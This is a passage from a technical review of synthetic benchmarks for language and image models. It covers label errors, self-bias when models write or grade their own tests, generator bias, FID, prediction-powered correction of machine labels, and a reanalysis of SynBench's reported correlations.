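GSM-Symbolic doesn't report how often a model solves one variant of a question but fails another, but this can be calculated from the spread in its accuracy across question sets. Let $p_t$ be a model's chance of solving a random variant of template $t$. The model then gets one of two variants right and the other wrong with probability $2p_t(1-p_t)$. If $s$ is the spread across sets of $N$ questions, written as a fraction, then $s^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$, so the average of this probability over templates is $2Ns^2$. For GPT-4o, whose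 spread is 1.87 points, this is 2 × 100 × 0.0187², or 7%.

The last column of this table shows what the chance would be if all templates were equally hard for the model. It would then be $2a(1-a)$, the highest possible value for a mean accuracy of $a$.

| Model | Mean accuracy on variants | Chance of different outcomes | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2b | 8.2% | 10% | 15% |
| Mistral-7b-v0.3 | 40.0% | 39% | 48% |
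| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 17% | 38% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 7% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 5% | 10% |

The most accurate models are the most stable, but Gemma2b is also fairly stable because it nearly always fails. A model with very high or very low accuracy has little room to vary. Variation relative to the maximum possible at a given accuracy shows no clear trend, so the best models may be stable simply because they are accurate.

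Comparisons under larger changes are also mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models, whose accuracy ranking stayed roughly the same from the unmodified questions to the most severe changes. Accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini and from 72% to 41% for Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini, the least accurate on the unmodified questions, lost the fewest points. The most severe level includes questions with impossible premises, which all four models nearly always got wrong, so these losses don't reflect only sensitivity to wording.

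Comparing related models gives better evidence about a trade-off because they have more in common. DAPO and SRPO are versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained further with reinforcement learning. This training raised accuracy on the original AMC23 problems from 33.4% to 92.3% for DAPO and 86.7% for SRPO, and consistency from 3.1% to 69.8% and 51.5%, respectively. Size also helped up to a point in FLUKE's arithmetic task, where the average $U$ was 10.8 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 4.2 for the one with 70 billion, and 5.5 for the largest, with 405 billion.

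None of these comparisons shows a gain in accuracy that made a model less consistent. Mirzadeh and colleagues came closest to finding a trade-off when they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 arithmetic questions, each with one extra clause. Accuracy rose slightly on new questions of that kind and fell on questions with two extra clauses. But both results are standard accuracies, on easier and harder questions, so they show that the training didn't carry over to harder problems, not that robustness reduces accuracy.

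## Label errors, generator bias and missing coverage

A model can score lower on changed inputs because it is fragile or because the test is faulty. Wrong labels, items that suit one model better than another, and gaps in what a generator produces can all create or hide a difference between standard and robust accuracy.

### Wrong labels and false gaps

Suppose a share η of the labels in a test is wrong and the task has many classes. A model that gives the true answer to a mislabelled item loses the point. A model that gives a wrong answer seldom picks the same wrong class as the label, so it rarely gains one. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, then

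$$\text{observed accuracy}\approx\text{true accuracy}\times(1-\eta).$$

If 1% of the original labels and 8% of the perturbed ones are wrong, a model that is truly 90% accurate on both sets scores 89.1% on the original items and 82.8% on the perturbed ones. It appears to lose 6.3 points, although the perturbation does not change its true accuracy.

The size of this false loss depends on how good the model is:

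| True accuracy on both versions | Score on originals (1% wrong labels) | Score on perturbed items (8% wrong labels) | Apparent loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 46.0% | 3.5 |
| 70% | 69.3% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 82.8% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 6.9 |

In a plot of these four models, the more accurate ones would look less robust. Label errors alone can therefore produce an apparent trade-off across models. Reporting each loss relative to the model's original score removes this false trend, because every model loses the same 7%, but that 7% is still an artifact of the label errors.

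In a task with two classes, a wrong answer always matches a wrong label, which offsets part of the loss in measured accuracy. The 90% model would then appear to lose 5.6 points. Wrong labels lower measured consistency across all versions of an item more. If 2% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, a perfect model can be scored as consistent on only 90% of items with five versions each, and on 82% with ten.

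Synthetic images end up with wrong labels when the generator misinterprets a class name or can't draw what it refers to. *StableRep* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion drew hammerhead sharks without the hammer. It also failed on "Andrex Puppies", a brand of toilet roll. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet using its 1,000 class names as prompts. The researchers reviewed the 300 classes that an existing classifier recognised least often, then rewrote the prompts for 105 of them. If every image in those 105 classes had shown the wrong thing, no model could have scored above 89.5%. Such errors cluster in certain classes, so a test set with a low average rate of label errors can still be useless for a particular class.

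Language models also make mistakes in answer keys. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write mathematics tests. Another model, o3-mini, judged an average of 87.7% of the answers correct, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. Some of those judgements may be wrong. If 12% of a test's labels are wrong, a tester can't distinguish a 90% accurate model from an 84% accurate one on altered questions without knowing the label error rate for both the original and altered versions.

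A tester can estimate the label error rate by having people check a random sample. If they find 16 wrong labels among 200 perturbed items, the estimated rate is 8%, and dividing 82.8% by 0.92 recovers the true 90%. But this sample is consistent with error rates from about 4% to 12%, which puts the corrected accuracy between 86% and 94%. The correction also assumes that hard items are no more likely to have wrong labels than easy ones, which is doubtful.

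Having models vote on labels is cheaper than having people check them. *WildSci* (2026) had several models vote on the answers to science questions based on research papers. On a sample of questions where all the voters agreed, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro matched the label 95% and 96% of the time. Where only a majority agreed, they matched it 79% and 80% of the time. Keeping only the unanimous questions would remove many wrong labels, but probably many hard questions as well, so the remaining test would overstate accuracy. Some wrong labels could also remain, because models can share a mistake.

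### When a model writes its own test

Wrong labels can lower one model's score and raise another's. Suppose models A and B each answer 85% of the questions correctly, and A generates the test labels, 12% of which are wrong. If A repeats those mistakes when it is tested, they count as correct and it scores 97%. B, whose mistakes are unrelated to A's, scores 75%. A therefore appears 22 points better than B, although the two are equally accurate.

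Yuan and colleagues found that this effect causes most of models' advantage on their own tests. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, once on a test the model had written and once on a human-written benchmark. The difference between the two ratios is the model's self-bias. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so a model that matched the reference average on the human-written benchmark would beat that average by about 10% on its own mathematics test.

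They then separated three possible causes:

| What the model under test supplies | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, by paraphrasing human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The questions, which o3-mini rewords and labels | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The labels for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

In mathematics the three effects add up to 0.137, more than the total of 0.103, so they overlap. Supplying the labels still clearly matters most, with several times the effect of choosing the questions or the wording. Some models showed no advantage on their own tests, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to contamination. If a model was trained on the human benchmark, its score there is too high, which hides its self-bias.

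In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six language models each write tests for three tasks, then compared the models on each other's tests. The tasks were recognising what a user wants, finding names in a text, and rating how similar two sentences are. Their "bias factor" corrects for the difficulty of each test. If a model scores 10 points above the average of all six on its own test, and 6 points above it on the other models' tests, its bias factor is 0.04.

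| Model | Mean bias factor | Lowest of six datasets | Highest of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.020 | −0.055 | +0.137 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.016 | −0.074 | +0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.035 | −0.102 | +0.009 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | +0.016 | −0.012 | +0.058 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +0.062 | +0.004 | +0.223 |

Maheshwari and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that small models favour their own data and large ones don't. They acknowledge that the GPT models show the opposite pattern. They report an average of −0.095 for Llama-3-70B, but that is the sum of its six results. The mean is −0.016, so the smaller Llama model favours its own data less than the larger one does. Only the Mixtral pair fits the conclusion, and Mixtral-8x7B's mean falls from 0.062 to 0.030 without one dataset of tweets and news. Each dataset has about 200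 items, so many of the smaller values could be due to chance.

The advantage grows when a model also grades the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and judged all three models' translations of them. Each model ranked first on its own test. On a scale from first to third place, the models ranked 0.26 to 0.55 of a place higher on their own tests than on the other two models' tests. When the models supplied only the texts and an independent program graded the translations, the advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 of a place.

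The texts explain part of this. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, the same short sequences kept recurring, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its competitors did. Models also seem to avoid writing what they can't translate. When Gemini wrote each Bemba text together with an English translation, instead of the text alone, its translation error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models are relatively weak. In major languages, all three translate almost perfectly, which leaves little room to measure a bias.

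### Self-bias in tests from 2026

More recent models can still rank much higher on test data they generated themselves. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge conversations. On conversations that GPT-5.5 generated, GPT-5.5 came second and Claude Opus 4.7 came 11th. On a parallel set that Opus 4.7 generated, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus rose to third. The other models' ranks barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated neither set, came first on both.

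An average over many models can hide generator bias in individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, models did only 0.5 points better on average on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks in all three attempts, compared with 46.4% of the others, and GPT-5.4-mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 19.0 and 18.5 points worse on theirs. These comparisons don't adjust for difficulty, so GLM's tasks may have been easier for all models. Leaving out each model's own-family tasks hardly changes the overall ranking, but it removes GLM-5.1's lead over the model in third place.

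*SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules that software packages use to specify compatible versions. Language models proposed many of the items, but two independent implementations of the rules determined the labels, so no model's mistakes could enter the answer key. Models had no significant advantage on items proposed by their own family, as one would expect if labels are the main source of self-bias. The evidence is limited, though, because each family had proposed only 60 items, and an advantage would have had to exceed roughly ten points to be significant. GPT-4.1's advantage was ten points (p ≈ 0.10).

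Pooling tests from several models helps when no program can supply the labels. Yuan and colleagues had the generators share topics, paraphrase each other's questions and revise their labels after seeing the others' answers. In mathematics, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the resulting tests reduced it to 0.022, and giving less weight to the tests that agreed least with the rest brought it to 0.014. Pooling works mainly by dilution, since each of seven equal contributors writes only a seventh of the test. Label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so a perfect model would still lose about 11 points to wrong labels.

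Self-bias affects a measurement of robustness most directly when the tested model writes the altered versions of human-written items. The model's advantage on its own text then raises its robust accuracy but not its standard accuracy, so it looks more robust than it is. In FLUKE, GPT-4o wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested. But people checked the answers, and GPT-4o was not the most stable of the large models on arithmetic, instructions, pronouns or names.

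### Image generators that share parts with the model

An image generator can favour a model that shares one of its components. Stable Diffusion v1.5 interprets its prompts with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, as *SynthCLIP* (2024) explains, though it doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. CLIP uses the same text encoder to represent the class names when it classifies a picture.

If a test designer enters "crane", meaning the machine, but the shared text encoder associates the word with the bird, Stable Diffusion draws a bird and CLIP labels it "crane". CLIP's answer is marked correct because it shares the generator's error, while a model that labels the picture a bird is marked wrong. A generator with a different text encoder, such as Imagen, avoids this particular overlap. In ImageNet-D, selecting images that CLIP models got wrong has the opposite effect, lowering CLIP's score.

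Shared training data is harder to rule out. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) shows that classifiers can identify which dataset an image comes from, even when the image was generated by a diffusion model trained on that dataset. Generated images therefore carry recognisable traces of the generator's training data. This may give an advantage to models trained on the same dataset, but how much it adds to their scores is uncertain.

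Training a model on images from the same generator as the test images makes the problem worse. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) examines splitting one generator's output into a training set and a test set. The model learns the generator's errors, which the test set also contains, so its score overestimates performance on real data. Testing on data from a separately trained generator reduces the overestimate.

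Filtering can introduce a similar bias. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that CLIP scored generated images, on average, at least as high as real web images for matching their descriptions, even though the generated images were less useful for training. A high CLIP score is therefore weak evidence that a generated image can replace a photograph. In text, *SHELF* (2026) cites evidence that neural search systems rank model-written passages well above equivalent human ones.

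Repeating a test with a second generator is a simple way to check for generator bias. *VIGNETTE* (2025), which tests models for social bias with generated pictures of people, first used images from FLUX and then repeated the test with images from Gemini. The results were broadly similar, so FLUX's peculiarities alone can't explain them. This check is less informative if both generators learned from the same images.

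### What FID can and cannot detect

Generators learn common cases better than rare ones. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 99% of natural images and 40% accurate on an unusual group that makes up the remaining 1%. Its overall accuracy is about 94.5%. If a generator never produces the unusual group, accuracy measured on its images would be 95%. That is an error of only half a point, but the test would contain no images from the group on which the classifier usually fails.

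Researchers often judge a generator by its Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They pass real and generated images through an existing network, called Inception, and fit a Gaussian to each set of representations. With means $\mu_r,\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r,\Sigma_g$, the distance is

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A low FID means that the two sets have similar averages and similar spreads in that network's representations. FID can reveal a generator whose pictures are blurry or nearly all alike. It does not use the labels, so mislabeling every picture would not change it. It also depends only weakly on rare groups.

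A one-dimensional example shows how weakly FID responds to a missing group. Suppose the common images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rare 1% follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. FID is then the squared difference between the real and generated means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the generator omits the rare group, FID is only 0.003. If it includes the group but shifts every image by a harmless 0.1, FID is 0.01, more than three times as high.

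Networks can also learn to tell generated images from real ones even when the generator has a low FID. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) trained networks to separate real images from the output of low-FID diffusion models, and most were more than 98% accurate. The generated images must differ from photographs in consistent ways, but these differences need not affect a test. LANCE's reconstructions were also generated, and the classifiers being tested recognised them almost as well as the originals.

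Whether an artefact matters depends on the task. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studies whether diffusion classifiers assume that objects have their typical colour, shape or size. A generator might make one of two objects larger or more prominent and so influence the classifier's answer. To prevent this, the researchers generated the objects separately and used code to place them in the scene. They also found the bias towards typical colours in a set of real images.

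*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tests one classifier on real images and on generated ones with matching demographics. The classifier was 99.6% accurate on the real images and 98.7% accurate on the generated ones, so its error rate was more than three times as high on the generated images. Adjusting its decision threshold on real data removed nearly half of the gap in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers treat that part of the gap as an artefact of the default threshold, and only the remaining one to two points as a real drop in performance on generated images.

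A test that lacks hard cases is usually too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares model-written versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities, with the human-written originals. The new items were often valid under the original guidelines, but they were easier for language models. Perturbing an easy item may also be less likely to make a model answer it wrongly, so a test like this can overstate both standard accuracy and robustness.

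### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

A small set of human labels can correct a large set of machine labels. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to this problem. The tester starts with $N$ natural inputs that have only machine labels and $n$ inputs that have both machine and human labels. Let $c$ be 1 if the model's answer matches the human label and 0 if not, and let $\tilde c$ be the same for the machine label. The estimated accuracy is

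$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde c_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\tilde c_i).$$

The first term is the accuracy according to the machine. The second measures, on the human-labelled inputs, how far the machine's verdicts are off.

Suppose that machine labels on 10,000 natural items give a model 86%, and 300 items with human labels show that this is 5 points too high. The corrected accuracy is 81%. Its variance is

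$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde c)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(c-\tilde c)}{n},\qquad \text{Var}(c-\tilde c)=d-b^2,$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the machine and the human disagree about whether the model is right, and $b$ is the overestimate, here 0.05. The first term is tiny because $N$ is large. The precision therefore depends mostly on $d$:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error in points | Human labels needed for the same precision |
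|---|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 81% | 2.3 | 300 |
| Corrected, with 12.5% disagreement | 81% | 2.1 | about 370 |
| Corrected, with 5% disagreement | 81% | 1.3 | about 900 |

The uncorrected 86% is wrong even though its standard error is only 0.35 points. At 5% disagreement, every disagreement is a case where the machine accepts an answer that the human rejects. At 12.5%, the machine wrongly accepts the answer on 8.75% of items and wrongly rejects it on 3.75%. The average bias is still 5 points, but the individual errors are less predictable, so the machine labels add little to the human ones. Above about 15% disagreement, this version of the correction would give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

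Boyeau and colleagues avoid that outcome by multiplying $\tilde c$ by a factor λ between 0 and 1 in both terms. Setting λ = 0 removes the machine labels, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. In the case with 12.5% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) extends this idea by adjusting the reliance on machine labels as evidence about their accuracy accumulates. If the machine labels are too inaccurate, it returns to using human labels alone.

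Boyeau and colleagues tested their method on five ImageNet classifiers, using each classifier's confidence in its answer to estimate whether the answer was right. The correction helped about as much as adding 50% more human labels.

To measure a robustness gap, the tester needs human labels for both the original and the perturbed items, because a machine that labels ordinary sentences well may do worse on altered ones. If each accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 points and the samples are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 6.3 points would be only just significant. Testing on original and perturbed versions of the same items usually reduces this standard error.

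### When the inputs are generated too

*AutoEval Done Right* uses "synthetic data" in its title to mean synthetic labels for natural inputs. Its method assumes that the human-labeled and model-labeled inputs are random samples from the same distribution. Generated inputs break this assumption, and even perfect labels would give only the model's accuracy on the generator's distribution.

Suppose a model scores 86% on 10,000 generated images and 81% on 300 natural photographs with human labels. Correcting the generated-image score by subtracting the 5-point difference just reproduces the photograph score, with the same standard error of 2.3 points. The generated images add nothing to this estimate because none of them corresponds to a particular photograph.

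Generated images can improve an accuracy estimate based on a small sample of photographs if the tester generates a counterpart to each photograph in the same way as the rest of the test set. The tester then corrects the accuracy on the generated set by the average difference within these pairs. This makes the estimate more precise if the model tends to be right or wrong on both images in a pair. The tester can also give more weight to kinds of input that are rarer in the generated set than in nature, but weighting cannot restore cases that the generator never produces. If a classifier can separate generated from real images almost perfectly, the two distributions hardly overlap and reweighting helps little. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) analyses theoretically when generated inputs can improve an estimate from a small natural sample.

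Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, generate test inputs for groups with too few natural examples, using tables of medical and financial records in which each row is a person. They train a generator on the whole real test set, use it to generate many more records for the small group, and test the model on those records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 when they used only the real members of each group.

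A generator can improve on the data it learned from by borrowing patterns from other groups, which makes the accuracy estimate more stable but can also bias it. If a model is 80% accurate on a group, an estimate from 10 real members has a standard error of 12.6 points, so a generated test that is always 5 points off would be better. The standard error falls to 5 points with 64 real members, and with more than that the real data are better. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of members or when it has many.

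They also train several generators and use the spread of the results to form an interval around the estimate. With five or ten generators, these intervals contained the true accuracy more often than intervals from resampling the real data. But all the generators are trained on the same records. If an illness looks different in a small group, and the records contain too few cases to show it, every generator may produce the common pattern for that group. The results would then be similar and the interval narrow, even though the synthetic data left out the kind of patients on whom the model fails.

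## Agreement with natural benchmarks

Generated test data are useful mainly if they help predict results on natural data. Researchers usually check this with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that equals 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising line. A high correlation can hide important disagreements, as three invented models show:

| Model | Natural data: standard, robust | Gap in points | Generated data: standard, robust | Gap in points |
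|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 70% | 10 | 70%, 50% | 20 |
| B | 85%, 72% | 13 | 75%, 60% | 15 |
| C | 90%, 74% | 16 | 80%, 70% | 10 |

Natural and generated results have a correlation of 1 for both standard and robust accuracy, so the models rank in the same order on both tests. But the generated test underestimates every model's standard accuracy by 10 points, and the gaps between standard and robust accuracy have a correlation of −1 across the two tests. The most accurate model loses the most accuracy under attack on natural data but the least on generated data, so the two tests lead to opposite conclusions about the trade-off.

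Agreement on absolute scores, on rankings and on robustness gaps each needs separate evidence. SynBench and SynTextBench scores aren't accuracies, so they can't match natural results in absolute terms. Synthetic tests that produce accuracies can be very inaccurate, as van Breugel and colleagues' estimates for small groups were. Most published evidence for SynBench and SynTextBench scores concerns correlations and rankings.

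### SynBench and 27 natural tasks

CLIP's developers published the linear-probe accuracy of many image models on 27 natural datasets. Ko and colleagues averaged the 27 results for each model and correlated the averages with several measures computed on Gaussian images:

| Measure | 2,048 images | 8,192 images | 32,768 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynBench-Score | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Validation loss (sign reversed) | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

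Validation loss is the error of an ordinary classifier on held-out images, here from a single Gaussian task. It uses no margins or reference curve, yet with 32,768 images it does as well as SynBench. Three older measures of representation quality reach 0.46 to 0.54 with the smallest sample and 0.72 to 0.91 with the largest. SynBench's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer images.

For comparison, Ko and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for accuracy on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions. The correlation is 0.57 for ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the results correlate with the SynBench-Score at 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the number of Gaussian images. They don't list the individual attack results.

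### What five models can show

The paper covers ten models, but the correlations with the 27 tasks rest on only five, because published results were missing for the rest.

| Model | Mean accuracy on 27 tasks | SynBench-Score (8,192 images) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.6% | 0.01 | 61.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.3% | 0.52 | 66.4% |
| Res50-SimCLRv2 | 75.4% | 0.69 | 47.4% |
| Res101-SimCLRv2 | 75.4% | 0.84 | 50.1% |
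| ViT-L/16 | 75.5% | 0.49 | 72.2% |

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is to transform it into

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r=0.89$, $z$ is 1.42. With five models the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.04 to 2.81, which corresponds to correlations from 0.04 to 0.99. Ten models would have narrowed it to between 0.59 and 0.97. The interval for 0.64 is −0.56 to 0.97 with five models, so the data can't establish that SynBench predicts natural accuracy better than ImageNet-C does.

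The accuracies in the table give a correlation of −0.22 between ImageNet-C and the 27 tasks, not the reported 0.64, because the two SimCLRv2 models do worst on ImageNet-C and close to best on the 27 tasks. The published correlations for SynBench and ImageNet-A do match the listed values, so the 0.64 is probably a mistake.

SynBench's result also depends largely on one model, ViT-B/32, which has by far the lowest score and the lowest accuracy. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.40 with 8,192 images, and from 0.92 to 0.48 with 32,768. The correlation for validation loss falls even more, from 0.92 to 0.18 at the largest sample size. The other four models are within 1.2 points of each other in mean accuracy, so there is little difference for any measure to predict.

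Someone choosing a model cares more about how the models rank than about whether the relationship is linear. The rank correlation is 0.36 at all three sample sizes. SynBench correctly ranks ViT-B/32 last, but it ranks ViT-L/16, the most accurate of the five models, second to last.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. In an appendix they give a 90% interval of 0.40 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92, and they add four EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks. With nine models and the largest sample, the correlation is 0.88, and its 95% interval is about 0.52 to 0.97. This is much better evidence, and it also shows a difference between SynBench and validation loss, whose correlation falls to 0.58.

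But the interval treats the nine models as independent draws, and they come from three families. Within the EfficientNet family, SynBench gets the order backwards:

| Model | Mean accuracy on 27 tasks | SynBench-Score (32,768 images) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 72.6% | 0.19 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 73.9% | 0.09 |

Much of the overall correlation arises because all four EfficientNets have low scores and fairly low accuracy, while both SimCLRv2 models are high on both. This is a difference between families, and three families allow few such comparisons. The score does rank three Swin transformers in order of ImageNet accuracy, with scores of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.27 and accuracies of 84.5%, 86.4% and 87.3%.

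### From the average to individual tasks

A developer usually has one task in mind, and the average over 27 tasks is a poor guide to how well SynBench predicts accuracy on any one of them. On the same five models, the score's correlation with accuracy is 0.96 for guessing the country where someone took a photograph, 0.91 for satellite images and 0.90 for car models. It is 0.30 for ImageNet, −0.30 for CIFAR-10, −0.50 for CIFAR-100 and −0.64 for flowers. Seven of the 27 correlations are negative.

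Ko and colleagues reply that no single measure could correlate strongly with every task, since the tasks rank the models differently. This is true and a good reason to aim for the average, but it also means that a high correlation with the average is of limited help to a developer working with a particular dataset.

The paper ranks SynBench and four other measures by their correlation with accuracy on each dataset. SynBench has the best reported average rank, 2.11, and validation loss has the worst, 3.68. However, the ranking contains a sign error. Good models have low validation loss, so its correlation of −0.99 with accuracy on PCAM, a set of tissue images, is almost perfect agreement. The published average ranks can be reproduced exactly only if that −0.99 is treated as very poor agreement.

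With the signs corrected, the average ranks over the 27 tasks are 2.65 for validation loss, 2.70 for description length (how compactly a classifier can encode the labels) and 2.80 for SynBench. The same sign error affects a comparison on datasets with more than 100 classes. Ko and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 for SynBench and 0.19 for the best rival, but validation loss has a correlation of −0.75. Since lower loss is better, this is stronger agreement than SynBench's.

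The correlation also holds for tasks unlike ImageNet-21k, on which several of the models were trained. It stays between 0.82 and 0.93 when only datasets beyond a given FID from ImageNet-21k are kept, although the strictest cut-off leaves four datasets. This supports the claim that the result doesn't depend on one kind of image, but varying the tasks doesn't make up for having only five models.

### When the larger model gets the lower score

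The clearest failure concerns ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. With 2,048 Gaussian images and ε = 0, SynBench gives them 0.33 and 0.26. On three sets of natural photographs, ViT-L/16 is better in both standard accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | ViT-B/16: standard, robust | ViT-L/16: standard, robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0%, 32.1% | 98.0%, 57.0% |
| SVHN | 65.4%, 5.2% | 68.9%, 8.4% |
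| TinyImageNet | 74.7%, 33.7% | 86.6%, 55.0% |

The mismatch already appears in the 2022 preprint, where Ko and colleagues list the same CIFAR-10 accuracies and describe the two models as generally on par.

In the 2024 paper, Ko and colleagues looked for the cause in the Gaussian data. They measured the distance between the noise images and each of the three datasets, then changed the covariance to reduce it. With the new covariance, the three colour channels are still independent of one another, but each value within a channel is correlated with the three before it and the three after it. If the program lists pixels row by row, as is usual, these are horizontal neighbours, and a pixel is still independent of the one directly below it.

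Correlation between neighbouring pixels also makes the class harder to detect, because the classes differ in average brightness and averaging cancels correlated noise less well. If a pixel's correlations with the next three are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the variance of the average is about 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times as large as without correlation. The class centres are then half as many standard deviations from the boundary, and a task that allowed 97.7% accuracy allows only 84.1%. The reference curve accounts for this, so a model isn't penalised just because the task is harder.

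The change affects the two models' scores as follows:

| Budget ε | Independent pixels: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | Correlated pixels: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.10, 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.07, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.12 |

Ko and colleagues conclude that SynBench now recommends ViT-L/16. That is right for every positive budget in the table, but the two models are tied at ε = 0, the setting they use for their main model comparison.

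A larger sample also brings the two models nearly level at ε = 0, without any change to the covariance. With independent pixels, ViT-B/16's lead shrinks from 0.07 with 2,048 images to 0.03 with 8,192 and 0.01 with 32,768. ViT-L/16's representations have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so its covariance matrix has nearly twice as many entries to estimate. Having too few images therefore caused part of the original reversal. At ε = 0, neither a different covariance nor a larger sample reproduces the difference on TinyImageNet, where ViT-L/16 is 12 points more accurate.

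### Does the repair count as a prediction?

The new covariance is well motivated, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. The new noise is also closer to all three datasets on two distance measures, neither of which uses class labels. For CIFAR-10, FID falls from 438 to 399, a small improvement given that the FID between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-21k is 115.

But Ko and colleagues chose the covariance to explain this one reversal, after they knew which model was better. The two models' scores were already close, so many changes to the noise could have swapped their order, including changes unrelated to photographs. One corrected pair is weak evidence that noise closer to photographs gives better rankings in general.

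The new covariance also reorders the other models. At ε = 0, one SimCLRv2 model drops from first to sixth among the ten models and the other from second to fifth, while ViT-S/16-DINO overtakes ViT-B/16-DINO. Ko and colleagues don't compare this new order with results on natural data. That comparison would have been a real test, because they hadn't chosen the covariance to rank these models correctly.

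Some natural benchmarks support the opposite order. ViT-B/16 beats ViT-L/16 on X-rays, magnetic resonance scans and one food segmentation task, and elsewhere in the paper Ko and colleagues cite those results as signs that the original scores are informative. If the original order counts as a success on X-rays and the repaired order counts as a success on CIFAR-10, no outcome for this pair could count against the method. A tester therefore has to specify in advance which covariance goes with which kind of data.

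A stricter procedure would first fix a rule for choosing the covariance, such as taking the one with the lowest FID to a set of unlabelled photographs. The tester would then rank models that played no part in designing the rule, and look at their accuracies only afterwards. *SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2026) shows that choosing synthetic data without labels can work in a related setting. Its estimates of the quality of synthetic training sets correlate with real performance on tasks that include sentiment analysis and image classification. For turning questions into database queries, training on the three sets with the best estimates gives 38.4% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for sets chosen indiscriminately. However, a good training set may not make a good test set, so this supports the procedure more than it supports SynBench.

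### SynTextBench and SentEval

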